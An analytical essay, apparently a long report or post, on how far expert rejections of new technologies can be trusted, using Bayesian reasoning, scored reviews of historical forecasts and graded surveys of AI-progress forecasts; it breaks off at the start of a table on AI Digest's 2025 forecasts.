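When an expert has just rejected a technology, you want to know how likely it is to work anyway. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Take the share of all cases in which the technology works and experts reject it, and divide by the share of all cases in which experts reject it. If *W* means that the technology works within twenty years and *R* that experts reject it, then

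P(*W* given *R*) = P(*R* given *W*) × P(*W*) ÷ [P(*R* given *W*) × P(*W*) + P(*R* given not *W*) × P(not *W*)].

Suppose that 10 percent of proposed technologies work within twenty years, and that experts reject 30 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 work, and experts reject 30 of them. The other 900 do not work within twenty years, and experts reject 810 of them. So 30 of the 840 rejected technologies work, or about 3.6 percent.

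Suppose instead that experts reject 70 percent of the technologies that work. A historian could then collect 70 embarrassing quotations from the same 1,000 technologies, rather than 30. A rejected technology would have a 70 ÷ (70 + 810), or 8 percent, chance of working. That is more than double the earlier figure but still below the 10 percent we started with, so a rejection would remain evidence against a technology.

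| Share of successes that experts reject | Share of failures that experts reject | Chance that a rejected technology works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 90% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 90% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 50% | 13.5% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. How much a rejection changes a technology's chance of success depends on the likelihood ratio, the share of successes that experts reject divided by the share of failures they reject. If experts reject both equally often, a rejection provides no information and the chance stays at 10 percent. A rejection raises the chance only if experts reject successes more often than failures. If they reject 90 percent of failures, the chance cannot exceed 11 percent, even if they have rejected every successful technology in history.

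One famous mistake proves only that the number in the first column is above zero, which eliminates the top row of the table. A longer list of mistakes raises the minimum only if we know how many successes there were in total, and it gives no information about the second column. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 10 percent. At 50 percent, the first calculation would give 25 percent instead of 3.6, so two people can agree about the experts' record and still draw very different conclusions from the same rejection.

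### Four cases and how people chose them

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird objected that Ord and Yudkowsky relied on at most four cases from the whole history of technology. He was more concerned about how they had found the cases, because they had probably searched for failed forecasts or remembered the ones that suited their argument. He reasoned that people who search for four such mistakes are almost as likely to find them if experts are right 99 percent of the time as if experts are right 1 percent of the time.

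Whether this is true depends on how many rejections there were to search through. If there were 1,000 and experts are right 99 percent of the time, we would expect about ten mistaken rejections, with a 99 percent chance of at least four. A searcher would almost certainly find four under either hypothesis, so finding them is almost no evidence either way, as Aird claimed. But if there were only 100 rejections, a 99 percent success rate would leave just a 2 percent chance of four or more mistakes, so finding four would be strong evidence against that rate.

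A list of four mistaken rejections would not show that experts are usually wrong. If experts are right 90 percent of the time, 100 rejections will almost certainly include at least four mistakes. A random sample would be far more informative. If someone drew four rejections at random and all four were mistaken, it would be very hard to believe that experts are right 90 percent of the time, because the chance of that result would then be only one in 10,000.

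Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological jumps for the research group AI Impacts, replied to Aird that even hand-picked cases are useful if they come from a short list. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 percent of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise. Kokotajlo thought both might be in the top 20, in which case the minimum for that group would be 10 percent.

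This is a good answer to the charge that chosen cases prove nothing, if whoever draws up the list ignores which advances were surprising. That is difficult, because surprise is part of what makes an invention seem important. The minimum also holds only for past advances. If the next advance comes from the same kind of process, two surprises in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

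Kokotajlo's figure also doesn't measure how reliable experts are. Hiroshima surprised most of the world because the project was secret, and flight surprised many people who had never asked anyone working on it. Even if we count every such surprise as an expert rejection, his figure belongs in the first column of the table, because it is the share of successes that people failed to expect. A minimum of 2 or 10 percent there is consistent with the 30 percent in the first calculation, so it gives us no reason to revise the 3.6 percent. Kokotajlo's argument does show that people preparing for the next major technology should allow for it surprising them.

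Another commenter argued that someone who knows very little can learn a lot from a small sample. He borrowed an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. If you have no idea what a jelly baby weighs, you can weigh one and learn whether to think in grams or kilograms. Similarly, he said, he changed his view of which theories made sense after learning that experts had confidently called something very far off when it was only months away.

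You can learn roughly what jelly babies weigh from a single one because you pick it at random and jelly babies are much alike. If a friend had searched a thousand packets for the heaviest one, you would learn from its weight only how heavy a jelly baby can get. The famous cases were chosen in a similar way, for how wrong the experts were. They show that an expert can be badly wrong about a technology that is nearly ready, which matters to anyone who thought this impossible. Aird agreed that the cases should change the mind of someone who starts out believing that experts are almost certainly right.

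Another objection was that Aird could always excuse a failed forecast, for example by saying that the speaker was joking or discouraged, and that the average twentieth-century forecast was probably no better documented. Such excuses are a real danger. Anyone who leaves out Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away, on the grounds that he was in a bad mood, should also leave out gloomy remarks that came true. The safest approach is to set the rules for what counts as a forecast before looking at any outcomes.

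Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all used the same few stories. This might mean that clear cases of experts failing badly are hard to find, though he thought it more likely that the three had influenced one another. He had not searched for other cases himself. Columbus, Carlson and Karikó don't settle whether such cases are hard to find, because most of the people who turned them down never said that what they proposed was impossible.

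### When to give a rejection more weight

A rejection deserves much more trust if it rests on a law that covers every possible method. Newcomb's law of size covered only machines of the same shape, but conservation of energy applies to every proposed perpetual-motion machine. Such a machine has to return to its starting position after each cycle with as much energy stored in it as before, so it can give out only as much energy as it took in during the cycle. This is true however cleverly its wheels, magnets or weights are arranged.

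Forecasters still need to check that the law rules out what people want. *Technology Forecasting* gives the example of mathematical proofs that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently in the worst case. Users may need only good approximate answers to ordinary cases, so these proofs, though correct, don't show that computers will never be useful for such problems.

Cold fusion falls between perpetual motion and flight. The advisory board wrote that cold fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in half a century and would require "an entirely new nuclear process". But fusion without great heat exists. A muon, a particle 207 times as heavy as an electron, can bind two deuterium nuclei closely enough for them to fuse. This method cannot provide power, because making the muons takes more energy than the fusions release. An expert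 who said fusion at room temperature was impossible by any method would have been wrong, even though Pons and Fleischmann's claim did not hold up.

Independent tests are the other good reason to trust a rejection. Suppose a laboratory looking for a new effect would find nothing 30 percent of the time if the effect were real, and 90 percent of the time if it were not. If the effect starts with a 10 percent chance of being real, one failure to find it lowers that chance to 3.6 percent, as in the earlier calculation. A second independent failure lowers it to 1.2 percent, and a third to 0.4 percent.

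The same assumptions allow a rough estimate of how strong the published evidence against cold fusion was in 1989. A laboratory would report heat 70 percent of the time if the effect were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Each of the five positive results therefore multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 7, and each of the thirteen negative results divides them by 3. Together the results multiply the odds by 7⁵ ÷ 3¹³, or about 1/95. A 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, becomes about 1 in 850. This estimate is based only on whether each group reported heat and ignores the missing neutrons.

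The calculation treats all eighteen results as independent. If the thirteen groups had all left out the same essential ingredient, their failures would count for little more than one failure, and the five positive results would outweigh them. Supporters of cold fusion said something like this had happened, and blamed the palladium, the current or the length of the experiments. The panel could find no difference in method that explained who saw heat and who did not. Groups had reported heat with many kinds of palladium, with currents far weaker than those in some of the failed experiments, and sometimes after only a few hours. The positive results could also have shared a fault, since most experimenters who used closed cells, which avoid one likely source of error in measuring heat, saw no heat.

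Opinions can depend on one another in the same way. If a hundred scientists reject an idea after each testing it, their agreement is strong evidence against it. But if they reject it because they all read the same article by Simon Newcomb, their agreement adds very little to his argument.

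## Scored collections of past technology forecasts

One way to avoid hand-picking cases is to check every forecast in a book or report. Reviewers who have done this found very different accuracy rates, such as 3 percent for one well-known futurist and 89 percent for a set of military forecasts, partly because they counted different things as correct. Nearly all the forecasts they checked were that something would happen, so the results show how often optimistic forecasters are wrong but provide much less evidence about sceptics.

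### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional forecasting. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant the innovation had arrived, a 3 meant it had not but still might, and a 4 or 5 meant the forecast was wrong. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

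About 45 percent of the 1967 forecasts passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers got the best grades. Forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50 percent in every other field. Albright attributed this to computers and communications equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster only had to assume that the trend would continue.

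Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected to get far more than 45 of their 100 bold forecasts right, though 45 may be a respectable score. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these opinions. This could mean merely that they thought most of the items had a good chance. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If they considered everything on the main list more likely than that, they gave each item a chance of more than 83 percent. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

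Each of the roughly 55 misses on this list was an innovation that came late or never. An innovation that arrived in 1975, thirty years before most people expected it, counted as an ordinary success, and one that Kahn and Wiener wrongly thought impossible would not have been on the list. Albright's study therefore measures how often they wrongly accepted a technology, but not how often they wrongly rejected one.

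### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Fye and colleagues (2013) examined 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as correct only if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. If someone predicted in 1990 that a device would appear in 2000, it had to appear between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14 percent of longer ones. Mullins, one of the team, later applied the same rule to a larger collection in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018).

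Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, scored forecasts more leniently. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements and could give partial marks. A technology counted if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country was selling it, had put it into use, even experimentally, or had tested a finished system. The average mark was 0.76.

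Rémi Coulom's forecast for Go shows how much the choice of scoring rule matters. In 2014 he expected a computer to win in about ten years, but AlphaGo won in 2016. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical win in 2026.

| Rule | Years that count as correct | Win in 2016 | Win in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 percent of the horizon | 2021 to 2027 | Wrong | Correct |
| By the forecast date | Up to 2024 | Correct | Wrong |
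| Within 100 percent of the horizon | 2014 to 2034 | Correct | Correct |
| Not before the forecast date | 2024 or later | Wrong | Correct |

Fye's team used the rule in the first row, and Kott and Perconti used the one in the second. The third row is the loosest tolerance Mullins tried when testing how much her results depended on the rule. The fourth is how she would score a statement that something is "ten years away", which she treats as a denial that it will come sooner. She might also have excluded Coulom's forecast, because her rules don't count a statement with "maybe" or "perhaps" as a forecast.

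Under the second rule, a forecast can count as correct even if the technology arrives much sooner than predicted, which is the mistake people accuse sceptical experts of making. Coulom's forecast counts as correct, for example, though he expected Go to take five times as long as it did. Kott and Perconti could therefore find a high average even if many technologies arrived much sooner than the forecasters thought.

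They also report two higher figures, using looser tests. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 percent) are at least half true, and 72 (89 percent) point to a line of research that has made significant advances and still attracts investment. The second test is too easy to measure accuracy, since Bhabha's forecast of fusion power by 1975 would pass it.

Kott and Perconti were harsh in removing the forecasts' caveats. A statement that a weapon might be possible if research went well became a statement that it would be available by 2020. They also scored forecasts that contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. For example, one author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another said that no ground or air platform would have one.

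The comparison between fields is more informative than the overall average, because the same judges applied the same rule to all the forecasts. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it matches what Albright found for a different period and set of forecasters.

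### Too early, too late or never

Mullins and her team examined 16 long-range reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to spaceflight. They found 761 forecasts clear enough to check and could determine the outcomes of 435. Of those, 152, or 35 percent, came true within the study's tolerance. Technology forecasts did slightly better, at 37 percent, and economic forecasts did much worse, with 17 of 91 correct.

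Unlike Fye's team, Mullins found that longer forecasts succeeded as often as shorter ones. This may be partly because, with a tolerance of 30 percent, a ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine.

She concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to put an event too early as too late. This would matter for the argument about experts, because if they were generally pessimistic, events should tend to happen earlier than forecast. But she could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened at a known date, which covered 236 of the 423 forecasts she analyzed. On average, those events happened about a year earlier than forecast. The comparison leaves out the other 187 forecasts. Some of them concerned things like population or national output, where optimism has little meaning, but a forecast of a machine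 that still does not exist was plainly too hopeful.

Mullins analysed 58 of the forecasts by panels of experts, nearly all of which came from a survey that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Nineteen of the predicted events had happened, on average about six years sooner than the panels expected, and the other 39 had not. A historian who started from the nineteen successes would be misled into thinking the experts had been too cautious, whereas someone who started from the complete list would conclude that they had expected far too much.

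The six-year figure may be exaggerated. An event forecast for 1984 that happens in 2040 will be 56 years late, but an average calculated in 2018 could not include it. Some events also look early only because of how the forecast was worded. The panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood this forecast, and Mullins excluded it from the main analysis along with eleven other extreme errors.

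Mullins reports that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but her numbers don't show this for the expert panels. To estimate a guesser's success rate, she assumed that each event happens at some point in a 59-year period and that the guesser picks a horizon between 1 and 36 years at random. The tolerance then covers 12.1 years on average, so the guesser succeeds 12.1 ÷ 59, or about 21 percent, of the time. The experts succeeded 17 percent of the time. Mullins found that the shortfall could be due to chance, so this result doesn't show that the experts were better or worse than guessing. In an appendix, she repeated the test without excluding any forecasts, and the experts did significantly worse than the guesser (p = 0.04).

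But this comparison unfairly favors the guesser, because many of the events never happened. If only 236 in 423 of them happen, the guesser's success rate falls from 21 percent to about 11 percent, which is lower than the experts' rate. So we can't tell from the data even whether the panels did better than chance.

None of the forecasts in Mullins's data said that something would not happen, so we cannot use her study to estimate how often experts are right when they make such forecasts. Under her scoring rules, any probability of 40 percent or less would count as a forecast that the event will not occur, so Fermi's ten percent would have been scored as wrong.

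Kott and Perconti describe one small study that did include denials. In 1981 researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care, nine that they expected within 30 years and nine that they did not. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts (72 percent) were right. The summary does not include how many of the five errors were denials, so the denials could have been right anywhere from 44 to 100 percent of the time. That range is too wide to be of much use, and the subject was not technology in the usual sense.

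### Muehlhauser's reasons for learning little

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. After reading it and several similar studies, he concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is hard to learn much of value from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, Mullins's team found two sources, but one counted people from the age of 15, and the two disagreed substantially.

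Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is an excellent result if they gave each a 50 percent chance, but a terrible one if they gave each 90 percent. Without a comparison, it is also impossible to tell how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser would like to compare forecasts with a simple poll from the same date or an extrapolation of the existing trend, but these are usually unavailable. He does not find Mullins's comparison with a random guesser convincing.

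He adds that the forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have planned to check the results. It is also hard to tell why some methods did better than others. In Mullins's data, 49 percent of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, compared with 17 percent of those from expert panels, but almost all the panel forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. The gap could be due to the use of panels, the people on them, or the questions RAND asked.

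Finally, Muehlhauser questions whether past forecasting exercises resemble present ones. Some forecasters now train themselves to attach realistic probabilities to their predictions, which Kahn and Wiener probably never did. Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work comes closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock gave political experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, so he knew how often someone choosing at random would be right. But when he published his results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates, and none of the 25-year ones had.

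These objections weaken the overall percentages far more than the comparisons within a study. We cannot say whether 45 percent was a good score for Kahn and Wiener, but it is still informative that their computing forecasts succeeded much more often than their others, although computing may simply have been easier to forecast.

### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Holden Karnofsky reached a more favorable verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, published in June 2022, when he was one of the heads of Open Philanthropy. He wanted to test people who had thought seriously about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are often called the "Big Three" of science fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions. Arb searched about a third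 of their non-fiction, ignored their stories, and kept predictions at least loosely connected with technology. The results below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Author | Correct | Wrong | Unclear | Share correct, leaving out unclear | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
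| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. He found Clarke's successes less striking and Heinlein's record really bad. Heinlein predicted both that there would still be no cure for the common cold and that medicine would conquer it. Overall, Karnofsky thought the three had done about as well as one would expect of reasonably thoughtful people who were not trying very hard.

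The scores depend on several judgement calls. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Counting unclear cases as wrong would lower Asimov to 35 percent, Clarke to 40 and Heinlein to 28. Clarke, whose law warns against believing elderly scientists who call something impossible, was himself wrong slightly more often than right in Arb's scoring. One of his misses was a 1949 prediction that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983.

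Some of the correct predictions were sceptical. Asimov said that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars by 2014. Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's successes amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting, and that Heinlein was right to rule out time travel. Karnofsky gives little credit for the easiest of these predictions, which is right for judging who had foresight. But to measure how often denials are right, one has to count the obvious ones too, or at least decide beforehand which to leave out.

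That September, according to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, the software engineer Dan Luu concluded that futurists' track record is quite bad overall, contrary to what Karnofsky and Arb had found. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, most of whom had made their names by forecasting. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3 percent, and found several others too vague to score. People he remembered as good forecasters did much better, but he admitted that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

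Luu and Karnofsky studied different people, which explains part of the gap. Someone who makes a living from startling predictions has a reason to make more of them, while Asimov could sell novels without making any. But Luu and Karnofsky also graded differently, as Kurzweil's case shows. Karnofsky cites an assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 that found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A later assessment of his predictions for 2019 found almost three times as many false as true. Even that is far better than the 7 percent Luu gave him, though Luu used a different list of predictions, which may explain some of the difference.

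Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions, so their conclusions could both be right. Karnofsky thinks past forecasters were overconfident but still able to say something useful. He considers a hit rate of 40 to 50 percent on bold predictions enough to justify giving weight to serious forecasts about the long-run future. Luu wanted to know which methods deserve trust. He found that the poor forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything and seldom examined their past mistakes, while the better ones knew their subjects in detail. Neither set out to measure how often people wrongly say that something will not happen, although both found many futurists who expected too much too soon.

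### What educated opinion misses

*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by Muehlhauser, describes the impression he formed from reading old predictions and histories of invention before he commissioned any of this work. He thought that educated opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will become technically feasible. People who specialise in thinking about the future judge feasibility better, he wrote, but they often expect things too soon and are poor at foreseeing social consequences or which inventions will sell.

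The scored collections support Muehlhauser's claim that futurists expect technologies too soon, since Albright, Mullins and Luu all found many predicted technologies that had not arrived. They hardly test his claim about educated opinion, because nobody has collected and scored what educated people ruled out. He called these claims impressions and wished that someone would do a systematic survey. Educated opinion can also differ from specialist opinion, and the two seem to have differed a good deal in the case of flight.

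His impression was based partly on AGI itself. For technologies that nobody had yet shown to be possible or impossible, he looked at which way opinion was moving. He gave the example of AGI, which few intellectuals thought feasible in 1955 and many more did later, so he took the trend to favour early believers such as Alan Turing. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion about AGI, but using his general impression as further evidence for AGI counts the same evidence twice.

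The research group AI Impacts studied the technologies directly, which avoided the problem of collecting opinions. Its researchers examined several dozen measures of performance, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives, and looked for sudden departures from the earlier trend. In 2020 they reported ten events that each produced more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. In an extreme case, the first atomic bombs produced thousands of years' worth of progress in the energy released per kilogram.

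This study included technologies whether or not an expert had been publicly wrong about them, so its cases are less hand-picked than the usual list of mistaken experts. They are still not a random sample, because the researchers chose many of the trends on the suspicion that they contained a jump. The study gives good reason to believe that large jumps occur, but the share of its trends that had one probably overstates how common they are in technology generally.

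Experts can also foresee a jump in performance. In 1940 physicists already knew how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and some were warning their governments. Someone who extended the historical trend in explosives would instead have concluded that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was millennia away.

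## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Most old technology forecasts came without probabilities. Since 2016, however, several groups have asked AI researchers and practised forecasters for numerical forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed to grade some of them. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in language, code and mathematics, and often overestimated it in games and robotics.

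### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity and to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. (The announcement *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the two numbers the other way round, apparently by mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered a question about AI.)

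By mid-2025, the outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those were about what AI systems would achieve, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
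| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are much weaker evidence for the experts' view of AI than four independent results would be. Independent results would favour that view by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the four ratios between the two groups' probabilities. The olympiad result alone favours it by less than 4 to 1.

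Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which was 60 times the actual amount. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

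Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for the olympiad, so a forecaster can score well overall and still make a large error about AI.

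The participants had some warning that AI might progress faster than they expected. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which its author had commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind. In mid-2022, around the time the tournament began, the author found that the actual scores were at the far upper end of what those forecasters had thought possible. The author admits to underestimating progress too.

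### Grading the 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 things, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, and received 352 replies. Respondents gave the number of years until each milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

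Levermore (2023) graded the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years later. To allow for the extra year in the definition of "feasible", he used the probabilities the experts had given for the first five and a half years. He judged that machines had reached 10 of the milestones, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Some of his decisions were debatable, and he thought the true number reached could be from 7 to 15.

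Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. To keep the work simple, he rounded down. If the experts gave an event a 10 percent chance of happening within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, he counted their forecast as 10 percent. Sorting his list by these rounded forecasts shows where the experts went wrong.

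| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (or less) | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The score is therefore

(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) ÷ 32 = 6.80 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.21.

Most of the penalty comes from the six milestones that machines reached even though the experts' forecasts, once rounded down, gave them only a 10 percent chance. These milestones included transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. The rounding makes these errors look worse than they were, and Levermore estimated that his shortcuts raised the score by 5 to 10 percent.

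The experts had the overall pace about right. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures) if they had predicted that everything would take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had predicted that everything would happen one and a half times as fast.

The experts were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Nine or so out of 32 is about 29 percent, and a forecaster who gave every milestone a 29 percent chance would have scored about 0.22, hardly worse than the experts. Levermore thinks the experts knew something about the order, because their score worsened to 0.31 when he randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts' advantage was real but smaller than his test suggests.

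The essayist Scott Alexander graded the same survey a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and called it "just right". By his count, the experts had set six dates too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range they were 90 percent sure of, because machines still could not do it. The experts had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and ChatGPT was doing so by then.

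Both gradings were done too early to catch some possible errors. The experts' median date for AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051. Levermore's method gave them credit for this forecast because no machine had done it by 2023. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, which is for school pupils. The contests differ, but 2051 now looks much too late.

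### Predicting what had already happened

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, so it included some milestones that machines had already reached. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Alexander's three judges agreed that this satisfied the milestone "Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker", but the 2022 respondents thought machines would reach it in 2027. They also expected machines to write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, though by Alexander's grading machines had done both in 2021.

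Some respondents may have read the questions more strictly than the judges did. Pluribus, for example, started every hand with a fresh stack of chips, unlike a player in a tournament. Respondents may also have assumed that nobody would ask them to predict something that had already happened.

Alexander tested this excuse with milestones that no machine had reached when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and his judges decided that it met five of them, which the respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which the respondents expected machines to reach the milestones also had almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. This is much harder to excuse, and it makes the success of the 2016 survey look partly lucky.

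Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with whatever delay sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem. Suppose researchers always say "six or seven years", and the machine arrives in 2023. That answer would look accurate if given in 2016 and years too late if given in 2022, although neither group knew anything about the date. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date slipped by three years. It would not have slipped if respondents had kept to their original dates, and it would have slipped by six years if they had always given the same delay, so their behavior seems to fall about halfway between the two.

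### All tasks or all occupations

The most quoted result of these surveys is a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year when the forecast chance of each event reaches 50 percent. The figures for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Those for the fourth, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

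| Survey | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These gaps make little sense if we take the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

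Grace and her colleagues say they do not know the reason, but the questions differed in a few ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks". Only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would hold science back.

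A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023 some respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance of HLMI by particular years, and their combined estimate reached 50 percent 34 years away. The published figure combines the two groups. Alexander attributes the gap to many respondents never having thought about the question and making up an answer on the spot. This seems likely, since many of them had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms.

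Neither 2047 nor 2116 should therefore be treated as the date that AI researchers believe in. The change over time is more informative, because the wording stayed the same. The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then another 13 years earlier in the fourteen months around ChatGPT's release. If respondents had learned nothing new, the date should have moved later as the years passed without HLMI. The 2023 survey invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample does not explain the shift.

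Survey results also depend on who answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The latest survey probably also had a bias in the other direction. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited replied, and Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

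### A year of forecasts by AI enthusiasts

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people in AI with high expectations of the technology. Half of them thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

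| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
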